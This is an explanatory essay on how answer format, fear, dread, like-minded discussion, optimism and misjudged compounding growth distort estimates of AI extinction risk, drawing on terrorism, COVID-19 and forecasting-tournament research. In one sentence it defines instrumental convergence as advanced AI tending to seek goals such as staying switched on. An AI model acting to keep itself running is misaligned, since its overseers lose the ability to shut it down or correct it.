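The probability people give in a survey can also misrepresent what they believe. In 1999 Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied why unusually many people answer "50%" when surveys ask for a probability. They concluded that many of these respondents had the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and meant that they did not know. Fewer people gave this answer when the survey showed a scale from 0 to 100% instead of a blank.

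A few such answers can raise a group's mean well above its median, and some of the experts in Lugar's 2005 survey may have used 50% in this way. But this does not explain answers such as 10% or 70%, and other people who say 50% mean it.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect of answer format alongside its 2022 tournament. In its survey, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten events with their odds, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails in a coin toss, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then estimated each risk by filling in the blank in "1 in X".

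| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For comparison, Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group of students that a particular cause of death had killed 50,000 people, and told another group that a different cause had killed 1,000. Both figures were true. The first group's estimates for other causes were typically only about twice as high as the second group's, even though its starting figure was fifty times larger. The students evidently had some idea how many people die from drowning or diabetes. The public seems to have almost no fixed idea of the chance of extinction, so people's answers depend largely on the form of the question.

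The size of the AI estimate relative to the estimate for all causes was more stable. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Many people may believe that extinction is unlikely and that AI is a major part of the danger, without having a particular number in mind. They may write 1% or 5% when looking for a small percentage, and one in a million when looking for long odds.

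A response scale can inflate estimates if its smallest answer above zero is still too large. Suppose 100 people believe that the chance of extinction is one in a million, but a form accepts only whole percentages. If 80 round down to 0% and 20 write 1% to show that extinction is possible, the mean is 0.2%, or 2,000 times what they believe.

The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. The examples included several very rare events, which may have drawn answers toward tiny numbers, just as percentages may draw them toward numbers between 1 and 99. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 in 15 million would have to be almost certain that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI cannot kill everyone, and few people have grounds for that.

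The follow-up also changed both the answer format and the examples. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested testing these separately, by showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others the odds of common events, such as rolling a five. One reader also asked whether AI experts would give lower estimates if they had to answer in odds. An institute employee, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it was probably smaller among tournament participants, since experts had mostly considered the risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if changing the format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, their 3% for extinction from AI would become 0.03%.

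The result is a strong reason not to treat a percentage given by a member of the public as a settled belief. The same person could answer 5% in one survey and 1 in 15 million in another without having become less worried.

### Dread and small probabilities

People can also react to a frightening outcome almost regardless of how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called "probability neglect". In the standard example, published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, or a chance of losing $20.

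| Outcome to avoid | Typical payment if the chance is 1% | Typical payment if the chance is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount students would pay to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. The students seem to have cared much more about whether a shock was possible than about how probable it was. However, the shocks were hypothetical, and different students saw each probability, so nobody compared the two directly.

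Other researchers doubt that dread explains the result. In 2010 Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued that people can easily multiply $20 by a probability but not a shock, because it has no obvious price. The 2001 paper also reported that most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favorite film star if both were certain, but preferred the kiss if each had a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a large 2018 replication project, tested this on thousands of people and did not find the same reversal. The evidence that people neglect probability in general is therefore weaker than the shock experiment suggests.

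Dread may affect what people want done about a risk more than how often they expect it to occur. Pachur and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many people die from various causes, and how much public money the government should spend to save one person from each. Feelings of dread influenced the spending answers more than the death estimates. They also cite a 1979 study in which people expected nuclear power to cause the fewest deaths of any hazard but rated its "risk" the highest.

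Those people were not necessarily irrational. An ordinary year without a nuclear accident is little evidence of how bad an accident could be, and a person may reasonably worry more about a technology that could kill many thousands at once. It is also reasonable to be concerned about a 1% chance of human extinction. A person neglects probability only if they would feel and act the same way about a 0.01% chance.

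Governments can respond to public fear, or to the lack of it, in expensive ways. Pachur and colleagues report that in 2011 German health authorities were about to destroy 16 million expiring doses of swine flu vaccine, worth €250 million, which they had bought in 2009 amid fears of a pandemic. Officials could not know then how severe the outbreak would be, so the unused vaccine does not prove that buying it was a mistake. By contrast, governments had been reluctant to pay for stronger levees in New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005.

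If people neglect probability, many who think extinction from AI is very unlikely should still be concerned about it. The 2026 polls fit this prediction, since far more Americans were concerned about human survival than saw a high risk of extinction, but ordinary caution would produce the same gap. A pollster could test which explanation is right by telling some respondents that experts put the risk at 10% and others that experts put it at 0.01%, then asking both groups how much they would give up to reduce it.

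## How fear and reassurance change estimates of danger

Fear can change how likely people think a danger is, as well as how they react to it. The closest test comes from the autumn of 2001, when researchers asked a national sample of Americans how likely they were to be hurt by terrorism within a year. Like people who now expect an AI catastrophe soon, the respondents faced a new danger with almost no record, and many were frightened. That year has passed, so their estimates, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be checked against what happened.

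### Americans after September 11

*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey conducted from November 10 to 29, 2001, with a final sample of 973 people aged 13 to 88. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group wrote about what made them most afraid about the September 11 attacks, then saw a picture and heard a news clip warning of anthrax and bioterrorism. Another wrote about what made them angry and heard about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The third wrote about sadness and heard about a pregnant widow. Everyone then estimated the chance of eight events in the next 12 months, for themselves and for the "average American".

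On average, people gave themselves about a 20% chance of being hurt by terrorism and gave the average American 48%, according to Vedantam's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), a *Washington Post* report. Jennifer Lerner, who led the study, said that even the 20% would have required a September 11 "every day and then some". That was an understatement, because a fifth of the US population was about 57 million people, and hurting that many in a year would have taken about 16 attacks a day if each hurt 10,000. There was no major terrorist attack in the US in the following year.

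Some of the answers were probably not real estimates. Among people who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, 44% gave exactly 50% as their chance of being hurt, compared with 20% of those who lived further away. Many who said 50% may have meant that they didn't know, as in other surveys. But leaving out everyone who gave that answer lowers the averages to about 16% near New York and 12% elsewhere, which are still far too high.

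Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, found that fear raised people's estimates of risk and anger lowered them. Participants were randomly assigned short news clips meant to evoke fear or anger, so the clips must have caused the difference. People who were already more fearful or more angry differed in the same way, although that is only a correlation. The angry group's estimates turned out to be closer to the truth, but their clip, which showed strangers celebrating, gave no information about the chance of another attack. Both groups' estimates were much too high, so the clips explain only a small part of the error.

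Fear of terrorism may have led to more road deaths. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported a finding by Gerd Gigerenzer that 350 more people died on American roads in the last three months of 2001 than in the same months of an average year. He suspected that many had driven because they were afraid to fly, although road deaths also vary from year to year for other reasons.

People do not always expect another attack after a terrible one. In July 2011 one man killed 77 people in a bombing in Oslo and a shooting on the island of Utøya. In *The day Norway cried*, a survey some months later, Norwegians rated their worry about further attacks at only 3.5 out of 10 on average, and people in Oslo were no more worried than anyone else. They had less reason to worry than Americans did, since the killer had acted alone and the police had caught him.

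### What people remembered predicting

About two-thirds of the American sample answered the questions again at the end of 2002. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) report in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* that these people then thought terrorism much less likely. They also showed hindsight bias, remembering their November 2001 estimates as lower than they had been. An intensive procedure to help them recover their original point of view failed. Making people afraid or angry in 2002 also changed how dangerous they thought the previous year had been.

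Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, found something similar in surveys from 2002 to 2004. More than half of respondents said that September 11 had not raised their estimate of the risk from terrorism. This is weaker evidence because nobody had recorded their estimates before the attacks, and some of them may have been right that their estimates had not risen.

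The same thing could happen with AI. If 2029 passes without a disaster, many people who were terrified in September 2026 will probably remember being only a little concerned, and so will learn less from their mistake. If there is a disaster, people who ignored the warnings may remember expecting it.

### Headlines about extinction

News about AI also raises estimates of the danger, though the measured effect is small. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

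The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which could easily be due to chance given how many effects the researchers tested. A person can also believe AI is capable of destroying humanity without expecting it to happen soon.

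Participants rated present harms as more likely even after reading about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public campaigns about AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They recommend talking about jobs and mental health instead.

Five headlines are much less exposure than months of frightening posts from people one trusts. The effect of those months could be many times larger, or it could level off after the first few posts. Researchers could find out with an experiment that changed what people saw for several months, but not with a survey showing that heavy readers of AI news are more worried, because worried people look for more news.

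A frightening story can also raise estimates of dangers it doesn't mention. In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who had read a newspaper-style account of one person's death gave higher estimates of how many people die from many causes, including ones unrelated to the story. Readers' mood seems to have mattered more than the story's content. Fear does not always spread in this way, however. In the 2001 survey, people near New York saw more danger from terrorism than other Americans did, but no more danger from flu or ordinary crime.

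### Anxious people and like-minded groups

Anxious people tend to think bad outcomes more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews found that patients with anxiety disorders gave higher estimates than a comparison group of the chance that unpleasant things would happen to them. Studies like this compare people who already differ, so they can't show that anxiety causes the higher estimates. People may be anxious because they think the danger is great, and anxious people may also have had more bad luck than most.

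Distress is not always linked to higher estimates of danger. *Alert but less alarmed*, an analysis of Australian surveys, found that people in psychological distress thought a terrorist attack more likely in 2010, but found no consistent link in the 2007 survey. In the US, *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) found that feeling anxious and seeing a threat were related but distinct, and went with different political views. Only a minority of Americans were highly anxious. Someone who gives a high probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore not necessarily anxious.

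Talking mostly to people who agree can push opinions further in the direction they already lean. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate small groups. After the discussions, members' private answers were more liberal in most of the Boulder groups and more conservative in most of the Colorado Springs groups. The researchers measured opinions about policy, not probability estimates, so the result applies only loosely to forecasts.

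Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a tool people can control and as an agent they can't. Those who held the first view were less familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that advanced AI systems will tend to seek the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final aims.

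Field suggests communicating these ideas better by starting with the basic concepts. But his correlations could mean either that learning the arguments persuades people or that people who already worry are more likely to read them. Only about one in ten of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, and only 10% of the people he wrote to replied.

The 2022 forecasting tournament offers some evidence that discussion among like-minded people does not strongly affect careful forecasters. Superforecasters and experts first worked in separate teams, so a strong effect should have moved the two groups further apart, but their views on AI hardly changed. However, they had to write down numbers and explain them, which people rarely do when talking with friends or colleagues.

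### Expecting to be luckier than average

Some well-known errors make people underestimate danger. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of 42 events, such as divorce or a heart attack, with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chances of bad events about 20% lower than their classmates' and their chances of good events 15% higher, so at least some of them must have been too optimistic.

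Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that most people can have a below-average risk. Suppose 90 people in a hundred have a 1% chance of some illness and the other ten have a 21% chance. The average risk is 3%, so 90 people would be correct to say that their risk is below average. Researchers therefore can't assume that everyone who claims a lower risk is deceiving themselves, and part of the bias may come from how they measured it.

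People can be too optimistic about their risk compared with other people's and still greatly overestimate it. Respondents to the terrorism survey thought they were in less than half as much danger as the average American, but their estimates of their own risk were still far too high.

Fear can also make people think, for a while, that they are in more danger than others. *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, describes earlier research on Polish students a week after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, when the radioactive cloud had reached Poland. The students thought they were more likely than other people to get radiation sickness. Californians also thought they were unusually vulnerable after an earthquake in 1989. Three months later they again thought they were safer than others, though their risk of another earthquake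 had probably changed much less than their view of it.

Weinstein's result has little direct bearing on human extinction, because nobody could expect to be luckier than average in escaping it. It is more relevant to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since most people could easily imagine themselves among the survivors.

### Growth that compounds

People also tend to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. In a familiar puzzle, which appears in *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment*, algae double in area every day and cover a whole pond after 60 days. They cover half of it on day 59. On day 53 they still cover less than 1%, and a visitor might reasonably think there was no problem.

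Suppose a country has 1,000 cases of a disease on day 0 and 2,000 on day 3. A person who expects steady growth will predict 1,000 more cases every three days, but the total may instead double every three days.

| Day | Cases if they double every three days | Cases if 1,000 are added every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 15 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
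| 30 | 1,024,000 | 11,000 |

On day 3 the two forecasts agree perfectly, and on day 30 one is 93 times the other.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes studies run in the second half of March 2020, as COVID-19 spread across the US. In one, Americans estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. In another, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who worked through the forecast in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered at once.

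The higher forecasts followed better from the information, but that didn't make them accurate. Five doublings in 15 days would multiply the number of cases by 32. Recorded US cases rose only 3.4 times, from about 190,000 at the end of March to about 640,000 in mid-April, because people stayed at home and the doubling slowed. Someone who understood exponential growth and extended the trend would have forecast about nine times as many cases as were recorded.

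People can underestimate or overestimate AI's progress. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a person who saw it go from one hour to two might expect it to reach four hours a year after it was at one, when the trend implies eight. Expecting steady growth in this way could be one reason so many forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on tests. Trippenbach and colleagues name it as one reason the public doesn't take extinction seriously. But the trend can also slow down, as the spread of COVID-19 did.

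### Forecasts of COVID-19 in spring 2020

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the pandemic's toll by the end of 2020. Nearly everyone answered between April 7 and 12, about two weeks into the UK's first lockdown. For each question, participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

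| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range contained it | Public whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |

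Experts and the public both badly underestimated how many people would die, even though they were forecasting during a frightening emergency with constant news coverage. This suggests that fear doesn't always inflate estimates of danger. The experts did better on every question, but their ranges were still much too narrow. On average, a participant's ranges should have contained three of the four correct answers, but the experts' contained 1.8 and the public's 0.5.

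The public also made opposite errors about COVID-19. The median person overestimated the death rate among those who caught it by a factor of more than three, but underestimated how many people would catch it by a factor of about 25. The two errors partly canceled out in the forecast of deaths. Fear may explain the overestimate, and misjudging how fast cases would grow may explain the underestimate, but the survey did not test either explanation.

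These "experts" were a mixed group recruited through social media, including 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. Scientists who advised the government might have done better. The infection figures and death rates used to judge the forecasts are also estimates. Even so, the forecasts of deaths were clearly too low, and other surveys found the same error. In mid-March 2020, a German sample forecast the country's deaths for the whole year, and actual deaths passed the median forecast within 16 days.

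Six years earlier, forecasters had instead often predicted too many deaths. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% of forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven best-case predictions were still higher than the final toll.

### Why naming a bias does not settle the question

Suppose a woman reads the warnings of September 2026 and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%. A skeptic could say her estimate is too high because she is frightened, has read too many vivid stories, and has friends who all agree with her. A believer could say it is too low because people underestimate compounding growth, expect bad things to happen to others, and calm down after a few months whether or not the danger has passed. All of these influences might affect her. If fear doubled her estimate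 and underestimating growth cut it to a quarter, she would have said 20% without them.

The experiments can't measure how large each effect is in one person or show what the right answer would be. The error in the terrorism survey is obvious because we know roughly how many people terrorists hurt, but the size of the danger from AI is in dispute. Both fear and the comfortable feeling that things will go on as they always have are reasons to check an estimate.

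### Checks that work in both directions

One precaution is to write down the event, a probability and a date. "I'm scared of AI" can't turn out wrong, but "a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036" can lose some credibility depending on what happens. Fischhoff and colleagues could detect their respondents' false memories only because they had kept the original answers. Their follow-up is good evidence for keeping a record, especially since trying to reconstruct the old estimate afterward didn't work, but it doesn't show that writing an estimate down improves it.

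The note should also say what would change the estimate, in both directions. If the woman thinks there is an even chance that next year's AI models will frighten her into raising 10% to 15%, then the absence of bad news must lower it to 5%, because

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%

If a person can think only of news that would raise her estimate of the danger, the estimate is either already too low or does not depend on evidence. Likewise, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should be able to name something that would raise his estimate to 1%. The experimental support for checking estimates this way is indirect. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were less overconfident on general-knowledge questions if they first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong.

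Comparing one's estimate with outside figures has better support. Silverman, Kent and Gelpi note in *Putting Terror in Its Place* that over 40% of Americans think they or their relatives are likely to be victims of terrorism, while the yearly chance of being killed by it is about 1 in 3.5 million. In an experiment, giving people facts about the relative size of the risk sharply reduced their fear. This works well for terrorism because the figures are reliable. Comparing AI with lightning strikes or plane crashes can push people toward tiny estimates without giving them any information about AI, as the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction suggests.

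It is better to look for other forecasts of the same event by the same date, including some from people who disagree. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The forecasts should be as independent as possible, so ten posts that repeat Evan Hubinger's 10% count as one forecast. No one kind of forecaster is always the most accurate. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) reviews comparisons between human forecasters and mathematical models, in which the humans tended to be better at predicting cases of disease but worse at predicting deaths from COVID-19.

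The last check is to make the estimate again on a calm day, without looking at the first answer. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same factual questions twice, such as what share of the world's airports are in the US. The average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either answer alone, and the gain was larger when the answers were three weeks apart. These results support averaging the two estimates, but not discarding the first because the second feels more sensible.

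Calm can mislead people as well. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments in which people became less worried about terrorism as time passed after a failed attack, and came to think the attack had been further from succeeding. How close it actually came does not change with time. If the woman says 10% in a week of alarming headlines and 2% a month later, she should check whether she learned anything about AI in that month. If she didn't, the drop probably reflects her mood rather than a change in the danger, and she can't tell just from feeling calmer which estimate is closer to the truth.
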